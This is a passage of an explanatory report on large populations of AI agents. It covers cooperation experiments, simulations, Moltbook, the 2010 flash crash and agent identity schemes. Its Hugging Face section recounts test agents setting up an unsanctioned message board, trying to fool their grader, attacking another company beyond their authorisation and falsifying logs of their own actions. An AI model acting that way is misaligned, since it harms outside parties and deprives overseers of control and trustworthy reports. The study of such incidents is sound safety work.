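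*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) uses the same design, with five agents running on the same model. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (September 2026) also uses GovSim, but gives agents a way to change their own rules. Smarter agents may not be better at sharing. The September 2026 paper cites a study titled *Corrupted by reasoning: Reasoning language models become free-riders in public goods games*. In a public goods game, each player can contribute to a fund that benefits everyone, and a free-rider takes the benefit without contributing. A model that reasons for longer may be more likely to work out that it can gain by free-riding.

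### Why a simulated million is not a million agents

Generative Agents, an early and influential simulation, had 25 characters in 2023. *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) can simulate social networks such as X and Reddit with up to a million users. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) cites a later paper on simulating human societies with a billion agents.

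These totals count simulated people, not agents at work. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), OASIS doesn't call a language model for every action, and not all its users are active at once. If 1% of a million users were active at each step and half of their actions needed the model, the simulator would make 5,000 calls per step. Even three active agents of the Generative Agents type are hard to run on ordinary equipment, according to the textbook.

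The simulated users are also much less varied and free than independent agents would be. If they all run on one model, they tend to make the same errors. They can choose from 23 actions, such as posting or following someone, and their actions are synchronized. One research team controls everything and can restart the simulation if something goes wrong. The simulated users have no owners with different interests and no money to lose.

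A simulator can also leave out the behaviour that people most want to know about. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) points out that agents in the standard version of OASIS are short-sighted and have no way to plot together. Studying collusion required adding private channels and a shared memory. The absence of plots in the standard version is therefore not evidence that agents don't plot.

Researchers can also save computing by replacing the language model altogether. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) describes naming games that can last 100,000 rounds. With 1,000 agents, that could take 200 million calls to a model. Instead, the simulation uses a table of probabilities that predicts the model's output after each possible history. The table closely reproduced the results of real model calls. This method works well when agents choose between two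 words and remember a few games, but nobody could write such a table for an agent that reads email and books flights.

These simulations are useful for studying how rumours or fashions spread through a crowd. OASIS, for example, has reproduced the spread of misinformation, polarisation and herd behaviour. The simulations are much weaker evidence about what would happen if a million companies and families each sent out their own agent.

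### From hundreds of agents to billions

Few experiments have changed the size of the group while keeping everything else the same.

| What researchers measured | Group sizes | Effect of a larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Time to agree on a name | Up to 200 | About the same number of rounds |
| Pull of the majority, without a reward for matching | Various | Weakened until agreement failed |
| Influence of chance on which name wins | Various | Faded |
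| Benefit of putting more agents on one job | 1 to 9 | Rose, then fell |
| Share of stubborn agents needed to change a name | 24 or 48 | Not tested, one size per model |
| Loss from having the weaker negotiator | 2 | Not tested |
| Survival of a shared resource | 5 | Not tested |

The largest careful comparison, *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), used small neural networks that learned to communicate from scratch, not language models. Communication succeeded 99.0% of the time with 10 networks, 97.4% with 100 and 95.9% with 1,000. If every further tenfold increase lowered the success rate by another 1.5 percentage points, a billion networks would still succeed about 87% of the time. Three data points are far too few to support such a long extrapolation, but they don't suggest a sudden collapse.

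Results about single deals are the easiest to extend to larger markets. An assistant that takes the first offer or bargains badly will probably do so whether the market has a hundred agents or a billion, because it still deals with only a few at a time. The total loss then grows in proportion to the number of deals. In a larger market, though, a buyer with a weak agent could collect offers from more sellers, which might make up for some of the agent's poor bargaining.

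The number of stubborn agents needed to change a convention among a billion is much harder to estimate. If the threshold is a share of the population, the 2% in the Llama 3 experiment becomes 20 million agents. If the threshold doesn't grow with the population, one agent might be enough. A share seems more likely when agents meet at random, because one agent among a billion would hardly ever meet the same partner twice. But real agents will mostly deal with a limited circle of others, so an attacker could change the convention one circle at a time.

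Large groups would probably do worse than the fishing results suggest. A million agents couldn't all talk to each other or easily notice who was taking too much, as five can, and each would bear a much smaller share of the damage it caused.

Better models could change any of these results. Even Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which Meta released three months apart, reacted very differently to stubborn agents. Much larger groups of agents have since interacted outside the laboratory, for instance on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but nobody can run the same group twice there.

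## What large groups of agents have done in the real world

The closest real-world tests of these ideas are the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, the social network Moltbook, and a July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. They involved far more participants than most experiments, but nobody designed them to answer a question, so it is often unclear what caused what.

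### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. At its lowest point the Dow Jones index was nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close.

Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the sequence in a joint report that September. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The program aimed to sell a number of contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

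Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. They soon began selling again, largely to one another. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This raised the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. The price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

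At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Buyers came back and the price began to rise. Individual shares took longer to recover because many firms had switched off their programs, leaving so few offers that some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

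*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun, 2017) examines the records of every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before. More than 15,000 accounts traded on May 6, and the paper classes only 16 of them as high-frequency traders. These 16 traded in much the same way during the crash as on the earlier days. They had always kept their holdings small, which did no harm until somebody wanted to sell far more than other buyers would quickly take.

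The programs behaved in the same way, which was sensible for each firm. The crash came from combining that behavior with a selling program that treated trading volume as a sign of willing buyers, so it is not quite the example of shared mistakes that Hadfield and Koh take it to be.

People still dispute how much the fund's program was to blame. The exchange pointed out that more than half of the fund's sale took place while prices were rising again. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader who had used a program to place large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year, but economists disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

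Trading programs differ greatly from agents built on language models. They can do little except place, change and cancel orders, and they affect one another only through prices and volumes. They can't exchange requests for help or devise a new way to make money. They are also much faster, since a language model often needs seconds for a single step. Investigators could reconstruct the day in such detail because every program traded through some firm's account.

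Regulators and exchanges have since added more automatic halts. Under a rule that took effect in 2013, a share can't trade outside a band around its recent average price, usually 5% either way for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. If it falls 20%, the market closes for the day. In 2010, a market-wide halt required a 10% fall in the Dow, which the crash didn't reach.

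The market-wide halts took effect four times in March 2020, when the pandemic reached the United States. The halts for single shares have a more mixed record. On August 24, 2015, nearly 1,300 of them took effect, and traders had trouble pricing funds that held many of the halted shares. Both kinds of halt can work only because trades go through exchanges that can stop trading.

### Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion forum modelled on Reddit, where AI agents write the posts and comments and people are only supposed to watch. It opened in late January 2026 and within days claimed to have 1.5 million registered agents.

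The security company Wiz found Moltbook's database open to anyone on the internet. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site's 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. The site didn't limit how many agents one person could register, so a short program could have added millions. It also didn't check whether an "agent" was an AI. Wiz concluded that Moltbook was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

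Far fewer than 1.5 million agents wrote anything in Moltbook's first days. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, collected the site's posts and comments up to the morning of January 31 and found 6,159 active agents, about 0.4% of that number. Later datasets are larger. *MoltNet* (2026) follows 148,000 agents over a month, and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents.

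| Unit | Number | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 1.5 million | About January 31, 2026 | Wiz |
| Human owners | 17,000 | About January 31 | Wiz |
| Agents that posted or commented | 6,159 | January 27 to 31 | Holtz |
| Agents followed for a month | 148,000 | January to February | *MoltNet* |
| Registered agents | Over 2 million | By February | *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* |

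Holtz counted 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments by the active agents. Nearly every post drew at least one comment, typically within 24 seconds, but 93.5% of the comments got no replies. The longest chain of replies was five comments deep, whereas discussions on Reddit commonly reach ten or more. If one agent had replied to another, there was a 20% chance that the other had also replied to it at some point, compared with 30% to 70% in some human social networks.

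Just over a third of the messages were exact duplicates, including more than 2,000 advertising a cryptocurrency named after the president. Holtz writes that seven messages made up 16.1% of the total, but the counts in the paper's table add up to about 7.5%. About 9% of messages contained the phrase "my human".

The site looked more sociable in network statistics, but a few extremely active agents made most of the links, and half the agents that took part had replied to at most one other. On average, an agent had replied to, or received a reply from, about 21 others. Agents in the largest connected group were on average fewer than three steps apart, slightly closer than Facebook users in the early 2010s. A message can spread quickly through a network like this even if there is little conversation.

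Holtz's data cover only three and a half days, with most of the activity on one of them, and a human forum might also look shallow in its first week. *MoltNet* covered a full month and still found little real dialogue, but it found that agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them on others. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites similar research in which agents moved towards the kind of content that attracted upvotes. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study that found the top tenth of posts received nearly 97% of upvotes.

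It is much harder to say how much of this the agents did by themselves. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* describes all participants as agents driven by language models, but Wiz showed that a person could post as an agent with one simple web request. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* adds that anyone who had taken an agent's key from the open database could act as that agent. Even a real agent may have been following its owner's instructions about what to write.

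The most famous posts are unreliable evidence. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, found that several of the most widely shared screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that never existed. Agents also wrote about a religion called "Crustafarianism", which many people took as a sign that agents were forming a culture. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes that public records alone can't show how much of this came from the agents and how much from the people prompting them.

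Moltbook did not end in disaster. Its maintainers fixed the database vulnerability within hours of Wiz first contacting them, and agents kept posting. An agent that wrote about "my human" was probably a personal assistant, and somebody's thousand advertising accounts were closer to ordinary spam. Neither is much like a population of independent agents.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and without open access to the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

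The most detailed account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, based it on six days at OpenAI. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. OpenAI wrote in its own technical report that it had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

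These agents were independent only in that they acted for an organisation rather than a person. Their principal, OpenAI, could have stopped them at any time, but for most of July the people able to do so did not understand what was happening.

The discussion among agents began with tasks that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found that these made up 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An agent with an impossible task and a large budget has plenty of time to look for a way to cheat. The longer OpenAI let agents work, the more likely they were to join the discussion.

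On the evening of July 8, one such agent left a note on an internal service that the agents shared for installing software. The note asked for ideas, and other agents replied. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one of them reasoned. Three hours after the first note, 53 agents had written nearly 1,200 messages, and by the end of July 13 the total was over 70,000 messages and files.

The next morning an agent with the same task but a much larger budget found the board. The first agent gave all its notes to the newcomer, which became the main organiser. METR estimates that the newcomer sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The agents it chose often passed parts of the work to others, and 9 of 30 agents that METR picked at random had at some point received work that originated with it.

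The agents also developed rules for working together. They wrote HOLD or VETO to stop others from changing something they shared. On July 9 an agent set up a personal mailbox, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent found the main message list too crowded and set up its own mailbox, apparently without knowing of the first. A neighbour took up the idea, and within another eight hours other agents were copying it. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name on July 13, some began to sign important messages with cryptographic keys.

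The rules often failed. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object, but none of them did so in time. Another found that somebody had changed a shared file despite its HOLD. At least one accepted a signed message without checking the signature.

Most of the joint work aimed to deceive the program that would mark the agents' answers. The agents mistakenly believed that this program would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of them spent days trying to get round this check. METR thinks they could have got full marks just by submitting the expected answers, which they had worked out how to produce within hours of setting up the board.

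The attack grew out of this mistake. Some agents thought that data held by Hugging Face might reveal how the marking worked. On July 11, after one of them reported a breakthrough, the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. Many recognised in their reasoning that this went beyond their task, and one noted, "The user only authorizes target server". METR found one agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out, but such doubts very rarely changed what an agent did.

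At about 1:30 a.m. UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that METR identified as the attack's most important coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13. By then the agents had entered parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded private code, but they had not found a general way to fool the marking program.

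### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. On July 19 an automatic alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in OpenAI's systems, and while investigating they found material from Hugging Face. The two companies compared evidence on July 20 and realised they were probably looking at the same incident.

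OpenAI then stopped the tests and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. Five days later it halted all training and use of the research model. It first described the message board publicly on August 5 at the Black Hat security conference, according to Fortune (2026).

Warning signs appeared for nearly two months before July 4, when the agents sent so much traffic that the shared service broke down. On May 12 an agent in a training run left a note asking whether anyone had a file it needed, and similar notes grew into a first message board. An internal team saw some of this activity around May 26. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym test that was using an improvised message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test.

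OpenAI repaired the service, erasing the old messages, and restarted the tests on July 7. By the next day, there was a new board. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders hadn't understood that the agents were talking to one another or why that mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

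The theory suggests that a hub is the easiest part of a network to watch and repair. That was true of the board once OpenAI understood what it was. Until then, having everything in one place helped the agents much more than it helped OpenAI.

### How the cases compare with theory and experiment

The Hugging Face incident fits the argument that the number of agents affects how often something starts, while the connections between them affect how far it spreads. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which set up at least two boards on July 8, about five hours apart. Once the main board was busy, a single agent's discovery could reach hundreds of others the same day.

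The mailboxes caught on much as names did in the naming game. But these agents had a practical reason to agree, and each could read what hundreds of others had written, while agents in the naming game met one partner at a time. Agents on Moltbook also picked up local norms, though people may be partly responsible for that. Groups of language-model agents probably do form conventions outside the laboratory.

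Agents on the message board were less selfish than the experiments on shared resources and free-riding would have led us to expect. They freely shared what they knew, and some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own runs. METR looked at many of these decisions and noticed no free-riding.

The agents may have been generous partly because they had little to lose, whereas five agents fishing in one lake each lose something by holding back. Agents with impossible tasks had little chance of success to give up, and many believed they had already disqualified themselves. Others had nearly used up their budgets. Some gave in to pressure from agents whose job was to recruit volunteers. Nearly all the agents were also copies of one model that OpenAI had trained to collaborate, and they had no owners with conflicting interests.

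Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a thousand agents can't usefully work as one team, and these agents mostly split into smaller groups with separate jobs. METR thinks the agents on the board reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. For instance, an agent normally can't learn how its answer is marked, because it stops running when it submits the answer. On the board, an agent about to stop running could arrange for some of that information to reach the others.

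This modestly supports the idea of "patchwork AGI", in which a group can do what none of its members can. But Krier and colleagues had in mind agents with complementary skills, and these were almost identical. Their numbers gave them more attempts and meant that some members could be spared. METR couldn't tell how much of the remaining coordination helped the agents and how much merely kept them busy.

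Being identical also led the agents to make the same mistakes, as the theory predicts. Hundreds of them accepted the same false belief about the marking program, and asking more copies for an opinion hardly helped, since they had read the same research paper and tended to interpret it in the same way. The shared error wasted the agents' time and gave them a reason to attack another company.

The flash crash fits a different part of the theory, about agents that react to each other faster than people can step in. A five-second pause was enough to interrupt the loop. A similar pause would probably not have worked on the message board, because the messages would still have been there when the agents resumed. Some agents did find the board after July 13 and copied the earlier agents' practice of signing messages.

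### The limits of three cases

None of these groups matched the one *Virtual Agent Economies* describes, in which vast numbers of agents act for different people and organisations, with real money at stake and nobody in charge. The trading programs had different owners and handled real money, but they were simple and all used a market with strict rules. Moltbook's agents had thousands of owners, but little was at stake except attention and some dubious cryptocurrency. The OpenAI agents were capable and persistent, but a single company ran them all.

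OpenAI had also switched off many of its usual protections to measure what the models could do. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it found that agents on the same benchmark were less than 1% as likely to break into systems outside their task when they had the instructions and software that its customers get. If that holds up, an ordinary customer's agent is much less likely to behave this way. But OpenAI's customers may well run more than a hundred times as many agents as the test did, enough to produce as many break-ins even if each agent carried a hundredth of the risk.

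We also can't estimate from three cases how often large groups of agents cause trouble. We know about these cases because they were spectacular, while a company whose thousands of agents checked invoices all year without incident would have nothing to report. Some evidence suggests that the message board was not an isolated event. METR mentions improvised boards in incidents involving other companies' agents, and its sources at OpenAI said that the models involved had tended to create them since at least May.

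The records have gaps. Nobody can reliably tell agents from people on Moltbook. At OpenAI, METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so it had to leave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR caught these agents making several errors and could not rule out that they had misled it. In about 7% of the transcripts, the original agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, though all the examples METR found were small tests.

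OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, agreed its seven questions with METR, and could remove confidential details from METR's report. METR says it received no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and that it disclosed in the report anything else important to its conclusions that OpenAI removed. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Those questions matter most for predicting what a larger group would do.

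## Identifying and registering agents

After Hugging Face announced the July break-in, the company and OpenAI took four days to realise that they were probably investigating the same incident. A label naming the operator on each of the agents' requests would have saved that time, although an agent breaking into a company has little reason to show one. Most agents aren't attackers, but a business that deals with thousands of unfamiliar agents a day still needs a way to tell them apart.

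Anyone dealing with someone else's agent needs to know which system it is, who it acts for, what it may do, and how to stop it or complain about it. Existing tools provide only some of this information. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that a website account separates one user's activity from another's, but not the activity of two agents sharing the account. The key an agent uses at one service doesn't identify it at another.

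### One purchase, step by step

Suppose Maria wants her assistant to buy a kettle. The assistant can use a credential, which is a short file with a digital signature, to prove that it has her permission. The credential's issuer makes the signature with a secret number called its private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if somebody has changed even one character of the file.

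1. Maria tells the company that runs her assistant that it may spend up to $60 on one kettle before Friday. The company issues a credential containing these limits, a serial number, the assistant's own public key and an address for complaints. Maria's name can stay out of it.
2. The assistant sends the credential to a shop's agent, which replies with a random number. The assistant signs that number with its own private key, which a thief with a copy of the credential couldn't do. The assistant checks the shop's agent in the same way.
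3. The shop's agent checks the company's signature, whether the company is an issuer the shop trusts, and whether a $45 kettle is within the limits.
4. It looks up the serial number in the company's list of withdrawn permissions, in case Maria has changed her mind.
5. Both agents sign a receipt with the price, the time and the serial number, and each side keeps a copy.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, works broadly this way. Many people instead simply give the agent their own password. NIST, the American standards agency, warned companies in August 2026 against reviving outdated security practices for agents. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, one of its main examples was password sharing, which leaves a bank unable to tell whether the customer or the agent made a payment.

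The signed credential protects against three attacks that Chan and colleagues describe: altering an ID on its way to the shop, forging one, and attaching a genuine ID to the wrong agent. It doesn't show that the issuer is honest or careful, or that Maria is getting what she wanted. If hidden text on a web page tricks her assistant into paying $59 for a bad kettle, the purchase passes every check, and only the $60 limit protects her.

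The limit of one kettle is also difficult for shops to enforce on their own. A malfunctioning assistant could present the same credential to 300 shops at once, and each shop would see a valid permission that nobody had used there before. Somebody has to keep a running total across shops, most likely the company that issued the credential or Maria's bank.

### The main designs

Chan and colleagues propose giving each instance an ID that combines a unique identifier with other information, such as a description of the system, past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that started it or that it started. They compare it to the number on an aircraft's tail, which an inspector can use to find that aircraft's maintenance history. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a later paper led by Chan, adds that IDs would let people act against one harmful agent, much as an operating system can restrict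 a single program.

Neither proposal includes performance tests, and Chan and colleagues don't say in their 2024 paper how many agents the IDs should cover. They recommend only limited trials and would still let agents without IDs use services.

The NANDA index is a more ambitious design, modelled on the domain name system, which turns a web address into the numerical address of a computer. Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DNS*, expect "billions to trillions" of agents and think the existing system updates too slowly for them. Their index would hold a record of at most 120 bytes for each agent, which would point to a longer signed document listing the agent's skills, certificates and current location. If an agent moved to another computer, only the longer document would need to change. *Beyond DNS* estimates that the index would therefore need about 10,000 times fewer changes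 than the domain name system.

The 120-byte limit looks too low, because the three web addresses in Raskar and colleagues' own example total 158 characters and the kind of signature they specify takes another 64 bytes. But even at 300 bytes each, records for a trillion agents would fit on fifteen 20-terabyte hard drives, so storage is not the main difficulty.

Raskar and colleagues also aim to handle 10,000 updates a second in each section of the index and to withdraw a credential in under a second. They publish no measurements of either and leave the detailed rules for withdrawal to future work. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025) describes a version in which people can browse agents on a website and sign in with a Google account to manage their own.

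Companies also need directories of their own agents. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) describes Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which automatically lists agents that a company builds with Microsoft's Copilot Studio or Azure AI Foundry. This could give companies much of the inventory that Gartner wants them to build, but not the agents that employees make with other tools.

### Standards work in 2026

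NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17, according to the National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The same month, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked companies what information an agent's identity should include, whether that identity should last longer than one task, and how to withdraw an agent's keys.

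They planned to adapt existing standards rather than invent new ones. One is OAuth, which people already use when they let an app see their calendar without giving it their password. The Model Context Protocol also relies on OAuth. But the project would begin with agents inside companies and leave out "external agents from untrusted sources", so it would not help a shop deal with a stranger's assistant.

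The paper drew more than 600 responses. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles, which apply to consumers as well as companies, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, which others can trace to whoever launched the agent. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

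NIST acknowledges that existing technology doesn't fully meet all ten. In September, NIST (2026) finished related guidelines on protecting access tokens, the digital passes that OAuth issues. The wider project is still collecting comments, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a web page from NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.

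The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used standard for signing in, told NIST that current identity systems can't give answers as detailed as people and agents expect. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, also lists agent identity standards among the things still missing. It distinguishes between agents that one organisation governs, agents whose owners have agreed on common rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no central authority. NIST's work has concentrated on the first kind, while *Virtual Agent Economies* is mostly about the last.

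### Short-lived agents

An agent may start a sub-agent that runs for only 40 seconds. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes giving every sub-agent its own ID and a verifiable link to its parent. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a scammer's agent starts sub-agents at several AI companies, and each one phones victims. Police who identify one of these sub-agents could follow the links back to the scammer.

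The scammer could break the links, though, by copying text by hand from one instance to another or by writing a program that combines agents from two companies. Neither company could then see the connection.

If 8 billion assistants each started and registered ten sub-agents a day, they would create 80 billion new records a day, or about 930,000 a second. At the NANDA index's target speed, 93 sections could handle them. A worldwide register of sub-agents therefore looks technically possible if the index meets that target, but almost all of its records would be for agents that no longer exist.

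A simpler method is for the parent to sign a narrower credential for each sub-agent. Maria's assistant could sign one that lets a sub-agent compare prices but not buy anything. The shop would check the company's signature on the assistant's credential and the assistant's signature on the sub-agent's credential. Nobody would have to add the sub-agent to a public directory.

### How quickly a person can withdraw permission

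If Maria discovers that her assistant is buying things she doesn't want, she needs every shop to stop accepting its credential. How long this takes depends on how the shops check it. The table assumes that the assistant makes one purchase a second.

| How the shop checks | Longest delay | Purchases in that time | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the issuer every time | About a second | 1 | The issuer learns where Maria shops |
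| Accepts only credentials less than five minutes old | 5 minutes | 300 | Assistants must keep renewing credentials |
| Uses a copy of the issuer's list up to an hour old | 1 hour | 3,600 | Long delay |

If 8 billion assistants were all active and renewed their credentials every five minutes, issuers would have to handle about 27 million renewals a second. If only 1% were active at a time, the number would be about 270,000.

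Raskar and colleagues combine credentials that last less than five minutes with lists of withdrawn credentials. The short lifetime alone guarantees only that a bad credential stops working within five minutes, so a shop that wants the promised sub-second withdrawal has to check the list at every purchase. In their example, other computers may also keep an index record in memory for an hour. If an operator removed an agent from the index, some shops might therefore still be able to look it up 59 minutes later, though they could separately discover that its credential was no longer valid.

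Withdrawing permission from an assistant should also stop its sub-agents. That works only if shops check the status of every credential in the chain, because the sub-agent's own credential may still look valid.

### One person with many identities

People who had agents on Moltbook had an average of 88 each, and the site set no limit. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one person poses as many people. John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, showed in 2002 that a system without a central authority can't rule out such attacks except under unrealistic assumptions.

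Signed credentials don't prevent one person from holding many identities, because all of the identities can be genuine. Suppose a shop gives every new customer $5 and an identity costs one cent. Someone who spends $100 on 10,000 identities can collect $50,000.

The shop is counting agents when it ought to count people. The auctions that Tomašev and colleagues propose have the same problem, and so do limits on benefit claims.

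Proof of personhood shows that a unique human is behind an account without revealing who. An issuer checks each person once, such as by examining a passport or scanning an iris, and gives them a single credential. In the more private versions, the person's device uses this credential to create a different pseudonym for each website. A shop can then recognise a returning customer, but two shops can't tell that they have a customer in common. Maria's assistant could present her pseudonym together with its own credential. It would need both because proof of personhood doesn't identify an AI system, as Chan and colleagues note.

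People could still lend or sell their proof. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about agent IDs, comparing the problem to adults buying alcohol for minors. If people would rent out their proof for $10, 10,000 identities would cost $100,000, making the $50,000 fraud unprofitable. A fraud that paid $20 per identity would still make money. The proof also doesn't show that the human is paying attention, since one person could authorise a thousand agents and ignore them all.

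Proof of personhood would exclude some people too. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official identity document. Proof of personhood also works badly for organisations, because in many countries one person can cheaply set up dozens of companies.

### Agents that never register

An agent that can pass for a person online doesn't need an ID. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* predicts that businesses that deal only with agents will be able to demand IDs, but that those that also serve people will find this harder. @IT reports that NIST considers distinguishing consumers from their agents an unsolved problem.

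Chan and colleagues suggest giving agents reasons to identify themselves. A website could slow down visitors who neither pass a test for humans nor show an ID, or let agents with IDs skip the test. A similar approach worked for encrypted web connections, which no government forced most websites to use. Browsers began to warn people about sites that didn't use them.

Such incentives will do little to persuade scammers to register, and an agent with no principal may have nobody to apply on its behalf. Chan and colleagues would therefore concentrate on services that an agent needs to do serious harm, such as those that move large sums or let it contact people. For example, a telephone company could refuse to connect an agent without an ID.

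### Registering agents, operators or hosting services

Instead of agents, a register could list only operators, the people and companies that run them, or hosting services, which rent out the computers. The table uses the earlier example of the firm with 100 staff that starts 2,500 instances each working day.

| What the register lists | Entries for this firm | What a victim can do | Main weakness |
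|---|---|---|---|
| Every instance | 625,000 a year | Ask for one agent to be stopped | Most entries are out of date within a day |
| Operators | 1 | Ask the firm to find and stop the agent | The firm may keep poor records or refuse |
| Hosting services | None of its own | Ask the host to disconnect the firm's computers | This also stops harmless programs, and agents on home computers have no host |

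Registering operators seems the best default, because it takes far fewer entries and fits how organisations already identify things internally. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes between local identifiers, which work only within one organisation, and global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. A public register could list the operator's global identifier, and the operator could use its own local ones to find the agent.

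The NANDA index would let a company list each of its agents separately or list only a pointer to its own directory. Raskar and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would get less information about the company's agents if it listed only the pointer.

An operator register depends on the operators' records, and even honest operators can be slow to understand theirs. OpenAI had logs of its agents' messages for weeks before its incident-response leaders understood them. Individual IDs therefore make more sense for agents that make large payments or contact many people, because a victim can't wait for the operator to search its logs. If the operator doesn't answer, the hosting service is a useful last resort. An entry in any of these registers shows whom to contact but doesn't determine who has to pay for the harm.

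### Tracking people through their assistants

Chan and colleagues warn that businesses could follow an assistant's ID from site to site, as they already follow people with cookies. An assistant might reveal more than a browser. If Maria asks her assistant to find a cheap pregnancy test, it may contact a hundred shops, and each will have a record of the request even though she buys from only one.

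An ID that doesn't include the user's name may not protect the user. The times and details of an assistant's activity could be enough to identify its user. The company that issued the ID probably also keeps a database connecting it to the user's account, and hackers could steal that database or a government could demand it. Businesses might rank customers by their agents' histories and wrongly refuse service to some. Advertisers or political campaigns could target a particular person's assistant and try to influence what it recommends.

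One way to protect Maria's privacy is to give her assistant a different identifier for each shop. Another is to reveal only what the shop needs, which modern credentials make possible. The shop might learn that the buyer is over 18 and has authorised up to $60, but not her age or name. Shops can also download the whole list of withdrawn permissions instead of asking about Maria's, so that the issuer doesn't learn where she shops. However, when she withdraws a permission, shops then take longer to find out.

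The NANDA index includes a way to look up an agent privately through a third party, which adds 30 to 60 milliseconds. This hides only who is doing the lookup, so it would protect Maria when her assistant looks up a shop, but not when a shop looks up her assistant.

These protections conflict with some of the reasons for having IDs. If every shop sees a different identifier, shops can't warn one another about a malfunctioning assistant, and police can't connect a scammer's calls without help from the issuer. A reasonable compromise would be for the issuer to reveal the connection between identifiers only when a court orders it. This puts a lot of trust in the issuer and the courts, and gives much weaker protection in countries where the government controls both.

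IDs could also get innocent people into trouble. A criminal who steals the private key of Maria's assistant can make it look as though her assistant sent the spam. Chan and colleagues say investigators probably shouldn't treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

### Who would run the register

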